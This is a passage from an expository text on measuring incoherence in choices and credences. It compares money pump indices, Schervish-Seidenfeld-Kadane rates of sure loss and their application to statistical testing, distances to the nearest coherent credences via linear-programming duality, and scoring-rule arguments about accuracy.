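The apple and pear purchases form a cycle worth 2 to the arbitrageur, and the pear and fig purchases form one worth 1, so the average is 1.5. If the price of the pear in the last observation rises to 2.01, the agent could no longer have bought a pear for what it spent on the fig, so the pear and fig purchases no longer violate GARP. That leaves only the larger violation, so the average rises to 2 even though the agent has become more consistent. The constrained total is 2 before and after the change, because both original cycles use the pear purchase and the arbitrageur could exploit only one of them.

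But a small change in price can make the constrained total jump. The agent in Murphy and Banerjee's discussion of ties bought (1, 3) at prices (1, 1), when (3, 1) cost the same, and then bought (3, 1) for 7 when (1, 3) cost 5. The constrained total is 2. If good 1 had cost 1.01 in the first period, the arbitrageur would have lost 0.02 in that round, so the rule would have forbidden the trade and the constrained total would have been zero. The unconstrained total would have fallen only to 1.98.

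The constrained total, like the Houtman-Maks index, gives a perfect score only to data that satisfy GARP, so it must be discontinuous. The unconstrained total is continuous, but only because it tests a stricter condition than GARP.

### Which model of utility to use

Echenique complains that talk of waste doesn't identify what the agent could have had for less. The theorems answer part of this complaint by showing that the agent could have had the same additive utility, and how much it would have saved. But they assume a model of utility. The total money pump measures how far an agent departs from a model in which money is worth the same in every period, or in which the agent can move it freely between periods. The constrained total drops that assumption and treats the agent's spending in each period as a limit.

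The unconstrained total can make a household look incoherent when it was only short of cash. Suppose the household that bought (1, 1) and then (2, 2) had only 2 to spend until its wages arrived. It couldn't have bought the larger bundle early for 4, even if it saw the saving. The arbitrageur's profit of 2 then comes from having enough cash to buy early, which the household lacked.

The constrained total has the opposite weakness. Suppose a driver with ample savings and a large tank needs the same amount of fuel every week, but buys one unit when the price is 1 and two when it is 2. Reversing the quantities would have cost 4 instead of 5. This looks like a mistake, and the total money pump measures the loss as 1. But the constrained total is zero, as it always is with only one good, because buying more always costs more and so GARP can't fail.

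Using either number therefore requires facts that the purchases don't reveal, such as whether the agent could save or borrow and whether its needs changed. Both models also assume that the value of a bundle doesn't depend on what the agent bought in other periods. A person who buys rice this week because they had pasta last week may violate that assumption without being incoherent.

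## The view that incoherent credences are measured by a rate of sure loss

Unlike a record of purchases, an agent's credences fix only the prices at which an arbitrageur can trade, not the quantities, so he can make the sure loss as large as he likes by raising the stakes. In *Two Measures of Incoherence*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1998) proposed dividing the sure loss by the amount invested in the bets. The agent's rate of incoherence is the largest quotient that an arbitrageur can achieve.

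The rate of sure loss depends on what counts as the amount invested. The 1998 preprint used two measures, the agent's investment and the arbitrageur's. Schervish and colleagues later added a third and considered two ways of combining the sizes of several bets, which gives six rates.

### Guaranteed loss and the size of a bet

De Finetti required an agent to buy and sell each gamble at the same price. Schervish and colleagues also allow an agent to name one price at which it will buy, its *lower prevision*, and another at which it will sell, its *upper prevision*. An agent can coherently buy a gamble only at 0.6 or less and sell it only at 0.7 or more, since it can prefer not to trade at prices in between. But an agent that buys at 0.7 and sells at 0.6 loses 0.1 whenever the arbitrageur makes both trades with it.

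With prices cᵢ and stakes aᵢ as in de Finetti's criterion, the guaranteed loss from a set of bets is

G = max {0, −supₛ Σᵢ aᵢ(Xᵢ(s) − cᵢ)}.

This is what the agent loses in the state that is best for it, or zero if it at least breaks even in that state. The size of a single bet a(X − c) can be any of the following:

- The agent's escrow is the most that the agent can lose on the bet.
- The opponent's escrow is the most that the arbitrageur can lose on it.
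- The neutral size is the bare stake, |a|.

An escrow is money that a party sets aside to cover its possible losses. If the agent pays 0.6 for a bet that returns 1 if it wins, the agent's escrow is 0.6, the arbitrageur's is 0.4 and the neutral size is 1. For any bet on an event at a price between 0 and 1, the two escrows add up to the stake, so the escrow rates are higher than the neutral rates.

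With several bets, Schervish and colleagues let the total size depend only on the sizes of the individual bets. They do not let gains on one bet offset losses on another before the division, because the divisor itself would then partly measure incoherence. For instance, if an agent bought bets on rain at 0.7 and on no rain at 0.4, and the two were treated as a single package, the most it could lose would be 0.1, which is also its sure loss. The rate would be 1, as it would for any incoherent pair of credences in rain and no rain.

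They impose seven conditions on the function that combines the sizes:

1. Multiplying every size by the same positive number multiplies the total by that number.
2. The order of the bets makes no difference.
3. Increasing one of the sizes never reduces the total.
4. A bet of size zero leaves the total unchanged.
5. The total is at most the sum of the sizes.
6. Small changes in the sizes make only small changes in the total.
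7. The total for a single bet is the size of that bet.

Many functions meet these conditions, including the square root of the sum of the squares, but all of them lie between the maximum of the sizes and their sum. By condition 5, the total is never more than the sum. Replacing every size except the largest with zero can't raise the total, by condition 3, and leaves a total equal to the largest size, by conditions 4 and 7, so the total is never less than the maximum. Schervish and colleagues concentrate on these two extremes. Since they divide by the total, the sum gives the lowest rates and the maximum gives the highest.

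### An event and its complement, each priced at 0.6

Suppose an agent will pay 0.6 for a bet on an event and 0.6 for a bet on its complement. The arbitrageur sells it both, with stakes a₁ and a₂. If the event happens, the agent's result is 0.4a₁ − 0.6a₂, and if not, it is 0.4a₂ − 0.6a₁. The better of these for the agent is a sure loss of

0.6 × (smaller stake) − 0.4 × (larger stake),

provided that this is positive, which requires the larger stake to be less than 1.5 times the smaller.

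For the neutral/sum rate, we divide the sure loss by a₁ + a₂. If r is the smaller stake as a share of the total, the quotient is 0.6r − 0.4(1 − r) = r − 0.4. The share r can't exceed one half, so the arbitrageur does best with equal stakes, and the rate is 0.1. For the neutral/maximum rate, we divide by the larger stake instead. Equal stakes are again best, and the rate is 0.2.

Equal stakes are also best for the four escrow rates. With stakes of 1, the agent puts 0.6 at risk on each bet, the arbitrageur puts 0.4 at risk on each, and the agent loses 0.2 for sure.

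| Size of a single bet | Rate with the sum | Rate with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Bare stake (neutral) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Agent's escrow | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Opponent's escrow | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The escrow rates in the middle column are the easiest to interpret. The agent is sure to lose a sixth of the money it put at risk, and the arbitrageur is sure to make a 25 per cent return on the money he put at risk. The arbitrageur's return can exceed 100 per cent. Konek, in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, considers an agent with credence 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The arbitrageur buys both bets for 0.4 in total and collects 1, so the neutral/sum rate is 0.6/2 = 0.3 and his return is 0.6/0.4, or 150 per cent.

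The same reasoning applies to any list of n outcomes of which exactly one must occur. If the agent's selling prices add up to q < 1, the arbitrageur buys one bet on each outcome and gains 1 − q. The rate is (1 − q)/n with the neutral sum, (1 − q)/(n − q) with the sum of the agent's escrows, and (1 − q)/q with the sum of the opponent's escrows.

Buying prices that add up to more than 1 are harder to analyse, because the arbitrageur may do better by leaving some bets out. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, compare buying prices of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.7, 0.2), which both add up to 1.5. Against the first agent, the arbitrageur sells all three bets and gains 0.5 on his own escrow of 1.5, a return of 1/3. Selling all three to the second agent would give him the same return, but selling only the first two gives him a gain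 of 0.3 on an escrow of 0.7, a return of 3/7. Dividing by the sum of the agent's escrows instead gives both agents a rate of 1/3.

### Prices that are wrong on their own

The normalizations differ most when a single price is incoherent by itself. Suppose a voucher is certain to pay 10, and an agent offers to buy it for more than that. If the agent pays 10.01, it is sure to lose 0.01, which is also the most it can lose, so the agent's-escrow rate is 1. If the agent pays 20, it loses 10 out of a possible 10, and the rate is still 1. The opponent's-escrow rate doesn't distinguish the two prices either. The arbitrageur can't lose on either sale, so his escrow is zero, and dividing a positive loss by zero gives an infinite rate. At a price of exactly 10, both escrow rates drop to zero. The neutral rate is the overpayment, which is 0.01 at a price of 10.01 and 10 at a price of 20.

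This is why the escrow rates are not always continuous. Schervish and colleagues report that the neutral/sum rate is always continuous in the gambles and their prices, and that every neutral rate is continuous when there are finitely many gambles to choose from. The escrow rates are continuous only if each price is coherent by itself, with some margin. For that reason, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, use the neutral rate for agents that misprice constants, as an agent might when unsure of a mathematical fact.

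A rate of sure loss should also satisfy dominance, which means that if two agents price the same gambles and one always loses more than the other to the same Dutch book, its rate for that book should be higher. Neutral rates always satisfy dominance because the divisor is the same for both agents. When the divisor is the sum of the agent's escrows, a higher price adds the same amount to the agent's sure loss and to its escrow, which raises any rate below 1. This can fail if one of the bets is a sure win for the agent, because an escrow can't fall below zero. When the divisor is the opponent's escrow, dominance can fail if one of the bets is a sure win for the opponent.

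The neutral rate has its own weakness, which is that it depends on units. If we rewrite the two bets priced at 0.6 as bets that pay 10 and cost 6, a stake of 1 on each loses 2 instead of 0.2, and the neutral/sum rate rises from 0.1 to 1. The escrow rates don't change. Schervish and colleagues accept this because an incoherent agent need not charge ten times as much for a gamble that pays ten times as much. But the agent in this example does, and rescaling its bets adds no new contradictions. The neutral rate is therefore safe for comparing credences, where every bet pays 1, but less safe for comparing prices of gambles on different scales.

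No normalization can have every attractive property. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, prove that a measure can't be continuous, be zero only for coherent credences, and also satisfy independence, the condition that dropping a credence that belongs to no minimal contradiction leaves the score unchanged. Suppose an agent has credence 0.51 in rain with wind, 0.5 in rain without wind and 0.8 in rain. The first two contradict each other because they add up to more than 1, and neither conflicts with the third alone. Under independence, then, the score can't depend on the 0.8. If we gradually reduce 0.51 to 0.5, the first two credences stop contradicting each other, so the score must approach zero. But at 0.5 the three credences are still incoherent, because the first two imply that rain is certain, so the score has to jump. The neutral/sum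 rate avoids the jump because it depends on the 0.8 throughout, falling only from 0.07 to 0.067. Giving up independence seems more sensible than accepting the jump.

### How a preference among tests becomes a bet

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *A Rate of Incoherence Applied to Fixed-Level Testing*, used a rate to distinguish slightly incoherent statistical procedures from grossly incoherent ones. They studied the practice of testing every hypothesis at the same significance level (the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis), such as 0.05, however precise the data.

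A statistician who tests hypotheses doesn't announce betting prices, so Schervish and colleagues infer them from which tests she chooses and which she turns down. In their example, an unknown quantity θ is either 0 or 1, and she measures it with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. She tests the hypothesis that θ = 0. A wrong conclusion has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, so the expected loss of a test, which statisticians call its risk, is its probability of error. If σ is 1, the best test at level 0.05 rejects the hypothesis when the measurement exceeds 1.645.

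1. When σ is 1, she could have used level 0.10. By keeping to 0.05 she has a risk that is 0.05 lower if θ = 0 and 0.1296 higher if θ = 1. In effect she accepts a bet that wins 0.05 in the first case and loses 0.1296 in the second, which amounts to buying a bet on θ = 0 with a stake of 0.1796 at a price of 0.7217 per unit.
2. When σ is 2, she could have used level 0.01. By keeping to 0.05 she has a risk that is 0.04 higher if θ = 0 and 0.0922 lower if θ = 1. This amounts to selling a bet on θ = 0 with a stake of 0.1322 at a price of 0.6975 per unit.
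3. Rescale both bets to a stake of 1. She buys at 0.7217 and sells at 0.6975, so she loses 0.0242 whatever θ is.

Her escrow is 0.7217 on the first bet and 1 − 0.6975 on the second, a total of 1.0242, so these trades give a rate of about 0.024. An arbitrageur can raise the rate by offering alternatives closer to 0.05, which move the two prices further apart.

The limits are the credences that would justify her tests. When σ is 1, a measurement at the cut-off of 1.645 is 3.14 times as probable if θ = 1 as if θ = 0. A coherent agent would be undecided at that point only if it had begun by thinking θ = 0 to be 3.14 times as probable as θ = 1, which is a credence of 0.7586. When σ is 2, the same calculation gives 0.6676. So she acts as though her initial credence in the hypothesis depended on the quality of her instrument. With the sum of the agent's escrows, the largest rate for two such trades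 is

(0.7586 − 0.6676) / (1 + 0.7586 − 0.6676) = 0.083.

Whether this incoherence is slight or gross depends on how much the precision of her data varies. If σ is 0.2, the level 0.05 test rejects the hypothesis whenever the measurement exceeds 0.33, even though 0.33 is much closer to 0 than to 1. A credence of about 0.014 in the hypothesis would justify this test. Combined with the case where σ is 1, this case gives a rate of 0.43. By contrast, an agent with a steady credence of 0.7 in the hypothesis would test at a level of about 0.026 when σ is 2, 0.089 when σ is 1 and 0.004 when σ is 0.2.

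The argument fails for the kind of test scientists use most, in which the alternative is just that θ is not 0. For the standard test of this kind (the uniformly most powerful unbiased test), Schervish and colleagues prove that no combination of such trades makes a Dutch book. A test's chance of rejecting the hypothesis changes continuously with θ. Whatever a trade gains when θ is exactly 0, it therefore loses, up to a constant factor, when θ is extremely close to 0, so the statistician can't lose in both cases.

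But the credences that justify using the same level at every precision are bizarre. The agent must be certain that θ is exactly 0, or closer to 0 than any positive number, or larger in size than any number. Nobody believes this about a drug or a school reform, so immunity from a Dutch book is not much of a merit here. The immunity also disappears if the statistician knows that θ lies within some bounds and lets the level depend only on how serious a false rejection would be, as textbooks often advise. In one such case, with levels of 0.1 and 0.05 for two problems where false rejections differ in seriousness, the sure loss is only 0.000155.

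### Why someone who doesn't bet might care

Malinsky (2015), in *Hypothesis Testing, “Dutch Book” Arguments, and Risk*, argues that these Dutch books should not persuade a scientist who is not already a Bayesian. The calculation multiplies each trade by a number to make the results cancel. For a gambler that number is the size of the bet, but it has no clear counterpart for a scientist testing a hypothesis. It can't be the number of times she runs the test, because repeating a test on the same data achieves nothing, and she can't run a test 5.6 times. It might be the probability of running each test if she chose between them by tossing a coin, but statisticians disagree about how the toss should affect the analysis.

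Malinsky's alternative adds up risks instead of using bets. If a scientist tests the same hypothesis on two samples, she presumably wants the total risk to be low whichever hypothesis is true. Using level 0.05 both times doesn't achieve this. In the example, if she uses 0.06 when σ is 1 and 0.04 when σ is 2, her two probabilities of a false rejection still add up to 0.10, but her probabilities of missing a true effect add up to 1.605 instead of 1.614. If she uses 0.039 instead of 0.04, both totals are lower than they are with 0.05 both times.

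This is a better argument for a working scientist, because it uses only error rates that she already cares about. It does assume that she cares about their total over several tests, so it doesn't apply to someone who will only ever run one. Malinsky therefore looks to fields where data accumulate for years, such as particle physics. Journals in that field generally accept the discovery of a new particle only at a significance level of about 3 in 10 million, whatever the sample size. He recommends lowering the level as the sample grows. That is right once the data are fairly precise, but between σ = 2 and σ = 1 the total falls if the level is raised as the sample grows.

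### Minimax estimation

A statistician who wants to estimate a proportion θ from X successes in n trials might choose the estimator whose worst expected squared error is smallest. This *minimax* estimator is

(√n/2 + X) / (√n + n).

It treats the data as if she had already seen √n earlier trials, half of them successes. With one real trial she adds one imaginary trial, and with four she adds two. Her starting point therefore depends on how many trials she plans to run, although that number is no evidence about the proportion.

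Schervish and colleagues exploit this by swapping her estimators at n = 1 and n = 4 for others that assume a different number of imaginary trials. Within the family of alternatives they consider, the best choice in both cases is 1.306 imaginary trials, which gives a neutral/sum rate of 0.0011. They leave open whether other estimators would give a higher rate.

Minimax estimation appears far more coherent than fixed-level testing, with a rate of 0.0011 against 0.083, almost entirely because the two rates use different divisors. The neutral rate for minimax estimation divides squared errors, which are small, by bare stakes. If one instead divides the loss from the same two trades by the sum of the agent's escrows, the rate is 0.080.

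### Acting well from an incoherent position

An agent that discovers it is incoherent may not have time to revise all its credences, but it can still price something new without becoming more incoherent. Suppose that its prices for three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur, are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and it must now price a gamble that pays 0, 1 or 2 respectively. Multiplying payoffs by prices gives 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, but the three prices add up to only 0.8, which leaves 0.2 of probability unaccounted for. Schervish and colleagues prove that, when the rate of sure loss is measured relative to the sum of the opponent's escrows, it does not rise as long as the agent assigns the missing 0.2 to a payoff between the lowest and the highest, which here allows any price from 0.9 to 1.3.

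The result also applies to conditional bets, which both sides cancel if some condition fails. Suppose the agent must price a bet on the third outcome that is off if the second occurs. A coherent agent would divide its credence in the third outcome by its total credence in the first and third. The incoherent agent can do the same and get 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, and this method never raises its rate of sure loss. Schervish and colleagues conclude that "You don't have to be coherent to like Bayes' solutions!" The result is weaker than that slogan, because the incoherent agent doesn't have to choose the Bayesian price as a coherent agent does. In this example, any price between about 0.43 and 0.71 would also avoid raising its rate.

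Seidenfeld and colleagues also consider an agent that starts with incoherent credences about some parameter but has coherent credences about the data given each value of the parameter. They show that applying Bayes's rule to more and more data brings the agent's neutral rate down to zero if, among other conditions, the agent doesn't rule out any value of the parameter at the start.

A low rate does not guarantee good judgement, though. Konek supposes that the agent with credence 0.2 in both heads and tails knows that the coin has a 0.2 chance of heads. The agent could become coherent by moving to 0.5 and 0.5, or to 0.2 and 0.8. Going halfway to either pair cuts the neutral/sum rate from 0.3 to 0.15, so the rate gives no reason to prefer one to the other, even though the agent's evidence clearly favours the second.

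### Whether it is a fault to have six rates

Different normalizations can reverse the order of two agents. One agent pays 0.6 for a bet on an event and 0.6 for a bet on its complement. A second agent sells a bet on each horse in a three-horse race for 0.25 per bet, and is sure to lose 0.25 overall. The second agent could lose 0.75 on each bet, so its escrows sum to 2.25, while its opponent's sum to only 0.75. The second agent is therefore more coherent than the first when the sure loss is divided by the sum of the agent's escrows (0.111 against 0.167), but less coherent when it is divided by the sum of the opponent's escrows (0.333 against 0.25).

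This disagreement is harmless, because the escrow rates are useful for different questions. A creditor of the agent would want to know what share of the money at risk is sure to be lost, while an arbitrageur with limited capital would want to know which agent offers the better return. The neutral rate is the best of the three for a third question, how bad the agent's credences are, because it measures the error in the prices per unit of stake and doesn't depend on which party has more to lose. It also corresponds to a distance from coherent credences.

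The choice between the sum and the maximum is harder to settle. Suppose an agent prices both an event and its complement at 0.6, and makes the same mistake about a second, unrelated event. Its rate under the neutral sum stays at 0.1, because the second Dutch book doubles both the loss and the stakes, but its rate under the neutral maximum doubles from 0.2 to 0.4. The sum is like the largest money pump index of any cycle, because only the worst contradiction counts. The maximum is more like the total money pump, since it adds up separate contradictions, but it also tends to give higher scores to agents with opinions about more things. An agent with a hundred small, unrelated contradictions can then score worse than an agent with one large one, and the seven conditions do not determine whether it should.

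## The view that incoherence is distance from the nearest coherent credences

A rate of sure loss measures an agent's incoherence by how much an arbitrageur could extract from it. Another approach measures how far the agent's credences would have to move to become coherent. If an agent has a credence of 0.6 in an event and 0.6 in its complement, the natural repair is to lower both to 0.5, a change of 0.1 in each.

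Measuring this distance requires knowing which credences are coherent. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) distinguishes two kinds of condition for coherence. The first kind holds because some probabilities determine others. For example, the probability of "warm" plus that of "rainy", minus that of "warm and rainy", must equal that of "warm or rainy". The second kind holds because probabilities lie between 0 and 1. An agent with credences of 0.8 in "warm", 0.7 in "rainy" and 0.3 in "warm and rainy" is incoherent even if it has no opinion about "warm or rainy", because those credences imply a probability of 1.2 for it.

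In each state of the world, every event has a truth value of 1 or 0. A list of credences is coherent exactly when it is a weighted average of the possible lists of truth values. For an event and its complement, the possible lists are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the coherent pairs are those that add up to 1.

### Two ways to measure the gap

Let q₁, …, qₙ be the agent's credences. Two simple measures are

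- sum-of-differences distance = min over coherent p of Σᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ|
- largest-difference distance = min over coherent p of maxᵢ |qᵢ − pᵢ|

For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the distance to the nearest coherent pair is 0.2 when measured by the sum of the differences and 0.1 when measured by the largest difference. Only (0.5, 0.5) minimizes the largest difference, but the sum is also 0.2 for (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) and every pair between them.

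De Bona and Finger study a family of distances that ranges from the sum of differences to the largest difference and includes ordinary straight-line distance. They prove that only the sum of differences adds up across separate conflicts, so under that measure an agent with two unrelated contradictions scores the total of the two. Only the largest difference can never exceed 1.

### Why these distances equal betting losses

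The figures 0.1 and 0.2 are also the same agent's rates of sure loss when bare stakes are combined by the sum and by the maximum, respectively. The match is exact for every set of credences, because finding the nearest coherent credences and finding the arbitrageur's best bets are dual optimization problems with the same optimal value.

Write vᵢ(s) for the truth value of event i in state s. The largest-difference distance is the solution to a linear program, which chooses a probability πₛ for each state and a number ε to

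minimize ε, subject to |qᵢ − Σₛ πₛ vᵢ(s)| ≤ ε for every i.

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, in which each constraint of the original becomes an unknown. Here the constraint on credence i becomes a stake aᵢ, positive if the agent buys the bet and negative if it sells. The dual chooses the stakes and a number G to

maximize G, subject to Σᵢ aᵢ(qᵢ − vᵢ(s)) ≥ G for every s, and Σᵢ |aᵢ| ≤ 1.

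The left side of the first constraint is the agent's loss in state s, so G is its sure loss when the stakes add up to at most 1. The two programs have the same optimal value by the duality theorem of linear programming. If the first program instead has a separate εᵢ for each credence and minimizes their sum, the limit on the stakes in the dual becomes |aᵢ| ≤ 1 for every i. The sure loss therefore equals the distance to the nearest coherent credences, measured by the largest difference when the sum of the stakes is limited and by the sum of the differences when the largest stake is limited.

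One can check without the theorem that the loss can't exceed the distance:

1. Take any stakes with a sure loss of G, and any coherent credences p.
2. The agent loses at least G in every state, so it also loses at least G on any weighted average of the states.
3. Since p is such an average, G ≤ Σᵢ aᵢ(qᵢ − pᵢ).
4. If the stakes add up to at most 1, the right side is at most the largest difference between q and p. If no stake exceeds 1, it is at most the sum of the differences.

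The arbitrageur can always reach this limit because a flat surface separates the coherent credences from the region of credences closer to q than the nearest coherent ones. Such a surface exists because both sets are convex and they do not overlap, and its slope gives the stakes. For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, with distance measured by the largest difference, the region is a square that touches the line of coherent pairs at (0.5, 0.5). That line is the separating surface, and along it one credence falls by as much as the other rises, so the best bets have equal stakes.

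De Bona and Finger proved both equalities in full, and they credit Nau with similar results in a 1981 technical report. Potyka had proposed both distances in 2014 for repairing inconsistent databases of probabilities, apparently without knowing that they equal betting losses.

The stakes must be allowed to take fractional values. In an earlier proposal by Staffel, the arbitrageur could only buy one bet, sell one bet or do nothing for each credence. De Bona and Finger found an incoherent agent that such an arbitrageur can't exploit. It has a credence of 0.3 in A, 0.3 in B, 0.3 in both and 0.2 in exactly one of them. Coherence requires the first two to add up to twice the third plus the fourth, but here they add up to 0.6 instead of 0.8. To exploit this, the arbitrageur must sell the agent two bets on "both" and one on "exactly one" for every bet it buys on each of A and B. The agent then pays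 0.8 and receives 0.6, and the payoffs cancel in every state. If the stakes are halved so that none exceeds 1, the agent loses 0.1. This equals the sum-of-differences distance, because lowering the credence in "both" to 0.2 restores coherence.

The escrow rates are also distances, but they measure each change relative to the credence. With the agent's escrow, a fall from a credence of q is divided by q, and a rise by 1 − q. With the opponent's escrow, a fall is divided by 1 − q and a rise by q. In the example, each credence must fall by 0.1, so the agent's-escrow rate with the sum is 0.1/0.6, or a sixth, and the opponent's-escrow rate with the sum is 0.1/0.4, or a quarter.

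When credences are conditional, the distance stays equal to the betting loss only if each change in a conditional credence is weighted by the probability of its condition. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in wind, 0.5 in rain given wind, and 0.7 in no rain given wind. The last two add up to 1.2, so the agent has to change them by 0.2 in total. But bets on rain given wind are called off if there is no wind, and with no stake above 1 the most an arbitrageur can be sure of taking is 0.1. De Bona and Finger report that the weighting also keeps the problem linear. The linear program has an unknown for every possible state, and the number of states doubles with each new independent proposition, but standard methods avoid listing them all and can handle thousands of credences.

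### Staffel's case for the sum of differences

The duality shows which distance goes with which normalization but doesn't determine which pair to use. Julia Staffel takes up that question in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*. Since humans can't be fully coherent, she wants a measure of overall incoherence that would show whether one incoherent set of credences is closer to the ideal than another.

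One of Staffel's requirements is that the measure reflect the size of the agent's errors. Zynda's 1996 measure doesn't, because it compares agents by which parts of their credences are coherent, much as the Houtman-Maks index is based on consistent subsets of choices. Suppose one agent has credence 0.5 in each of a hundred events and 0.501 in its complement, while another has 0.95 in both. The same parts of their credences are coherent, so Zynda's measure can't distinguish them. Zynda acknowledged that someone whose credences were all close to coherent ones could do very badly on his measure, but he considered closeness a different, though also interesting, notion. Staffel replies that closeness is what people usually have in mind when they ask how far someone is from coherence, which seems right.

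The escrow rates can also fail to meet this requirement. The agent's-escrow rate is 1 for any positive credence in a contradiction, whether 0.001 or 0.9, just as it was 1 for any overpriced voucher.

Staffel also requires a measure to count every part of an agent's incoherence. The neutral/sum rate fails this requirement because it reflects only the worst contradiction. In one of her examples, an agent has a credence of 0.6 in a proposition, 0.5 in its negation and 0.9 in a tautology. The agent's rate is 0.1 because of the tautology alone, and would still be 0.1 if the agent corrected the other two credences.

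This is a serious fault when judging whether reasoning has improved an agent's opinions. Suppose an agent has ten unrelated pairs of credences, each 0.6 and 0.6, and after some thought makes nine of them coherent but lets the tenth drift to 0.61 and 0.61. Its neutral/sum rate rises from 0.1 to 0.11, while the sum-of-differences distance falls from 2 to 0.22.

The two remaining measures, the neutral/maximum rate and its partner, the sum-of-differences distance, suit Staffel's purpose best if the agents being compared have opinions about the same propositions. Otherwise an agent could lower its score by dropping its opinions on difficult propositions. Dividing by the number of credences would create the opposite problem, because an agent could then improve its average by adding trivial opinions that it is sure to get right.

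### A reason to care about distance that involves no bets

For these normalizations, the two views give the same number because of the duality, but why that number matters is still open. Being far from coherence may be bad because it exposes the agent to loss, or the loss may be only a symptom of credences that are wrong in some other way. De Bona and Finger cite critics who complain that a distance between probabilities is merely geometrical, and reply by pointing to the bets. But this reply makes the distance view depend on the arbitrageur, which the view was supposed to do without.

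According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, de Finetti worried that an agent might choose its announced prices in anticipation of how its opponent would bet. He therefore gave a second criterion of coherence with no opponent. The agent incurs a penalty of (vᵢ − qᵢ)² for each event, where qᵢ is its credence and vᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Its credences are incoherent if some other credences would have a smaller total penalty in every state. For example, credences of 0.6 in an event and 0.6 in its negation have a total penalty of 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whatever happens, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a total penalty of 0.5.

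De Finetti showed that credences fail this criterion exactly when they fail the betting one. He represented credences as a point in space and each possible state as a corner of the coherent set, so the total penalty is the squared distance from the point to the corner of the true state. If the point is outside the set, the nearest point in the set is closer to every corner. If the point is in the set, no other point is closer to every corner.

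The argument also shows that the squared distance is the largest reduction in penalty that the agent can guarantee by changing its credences. Let q* be the nearest coherent credences. At q*, the angle between the direction to q and the direction to any corner is at least a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, moving to q* therefore reduces the penalty in every state by at least the squared distance from q to q*. Moving to any other credences f cannot guarantee more. Since q* is a weighted average of the corners, the reduction from moving to f, averaged with the same weights, is the squared distance from q to q* minus the squared distance from f to q*. In at least one state, the reduction is therefore no larger than the squared distance from q to q*. In the example, the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, and the penalty falls by 0.02 in both states.

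The distance from an agent's credences to the nearest coherent ones is closely analogous to the money an arbitrageur can take from the agent. Both measure a certain loss, the first in accuracy and the second in money. An agent that never bets has no reason to fear losing money this way, but it may still want its opinions to be close to the truth.

Squared error is one of many *strictly proper scoring rules*. A scoring rule sets the penalty for each credence once the truth is known, and it is strictly proper if an agent always minimizes its expected penalty by reporting its actual credence. Each such rule has its own kind of distance, called a divergence, which is the extra penalty a coherent agent with credences p would expect from using q instead. For squared error, this is the squared distance. The logarithmic rule, whose penalty is minus the logarithm of the credence given to the truth,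 gives a divergence of about 0.04 for the agent with 0.6 and 0.6.

Schervish and colleagues report that de Finetti's argument extends to all continuous strictly proper scoring rules, so for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones have a smaller penalty in every state. If the rule has jumps, such coherent credences may not exist. Schervish and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, an agent could still guarantee an improvement by choosing its credences at random in a suitable way.

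### Whether moving closer to coherence helps

These results show that full coherence has an advantage, but not whether an agent benefits from becoming only somewhat more coherent. In *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), De Bona and Staffel measure incoherence by the divergence to the nearest coherent credences. They show that if the scoring rule is continuous, strictly proper and convex, every step along the straight line to those credences makes the agent more accurate in every state. A rule is convex if the penalty for the average of two sets of credences is never worse than the average of their penalties.

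The nearest coherent credences q* have a smaller penalty than q in every state. Any point between q and q* is a weighted average of the two, so by convexity its penalty is at most the same weighted average of their penalties, which is less than the penalty of q. For example, moving halfway from credences of 0.6 and 0.6 to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 and 0.5, gives 0.55 and 0.55 and lowers the squared-error penalty in either state from 0.52 to 0.505.

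The step also reduces how much bets can extract from the agent. Moving a fraction λ of the way to any coherent credences cuts the neutral rates by at least that fraction. This is because any other coherent credences, if moved the same fraction toward the same target, stay coherent, and the gap between them and the agent's credences shrinks by λ. At 0.55 and 0.55, the neutral/sum rate is 0.05 instead of 0.1.

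However, the direction of the move matters for accuracy. By the sum of differences, (0.6, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.5) are equally close to (0.6, 0.6). But if the first event doesn't happen, moving to (0.6, 0.4) raises the squared-error penalty from 0.52 to 0.72. The sum of differences, which Staffel prefers for measuring overall incoherence, therefore doesn't by itself pick out a move that is sure to improve accuracy. The agent needs the divergence that corresponds to its scoring rule to find such a move.

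A less incoherent agent is also not always more accurate than a more incoherent one. Credences of 0.9 and 0.15 are much closer to coherence than 0.6 and 0.6, but if the first event doesn't happen, their penalty is about 1.53, compared with 0.52 for the other pair. De Bona and Staffel's guarantee covers an agent that moves along a particular line, not comparisons between arbitrary agents.

Even on that line, a guaranteed improvement may not be the best one available. Konek returns to the agent that has credences of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails and knows that the chance of heads is 0.2. Moving halfway to the nearest coherent pair gives 0.35 and 0.35, which is certain to improve accuracy. Moving halfway to the known chances gives 0.2 and 0.5, which will reduce accuracy if the coin lands heads. But given the chances, the second move has the lower expected penalty, 0.41 compared with 0.545. Konek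 notes that Staffel offers her theory as a way to evaluate credences, not as general advice on revising them.

Konek also doubts that a smaller sure loss is the right practical benefit to consider alongside accuracy. He would instead use *guidance value*, which is based on how far the actions a credence recommends fall short of the best available ones, averaged over the decisions the agent might face. He proves that under weak assumptions this average is a strictly proper scoring rule. An agent may then have one scoring rule for accuracy and another for guidance, and would want a single change to its credences that improves both.

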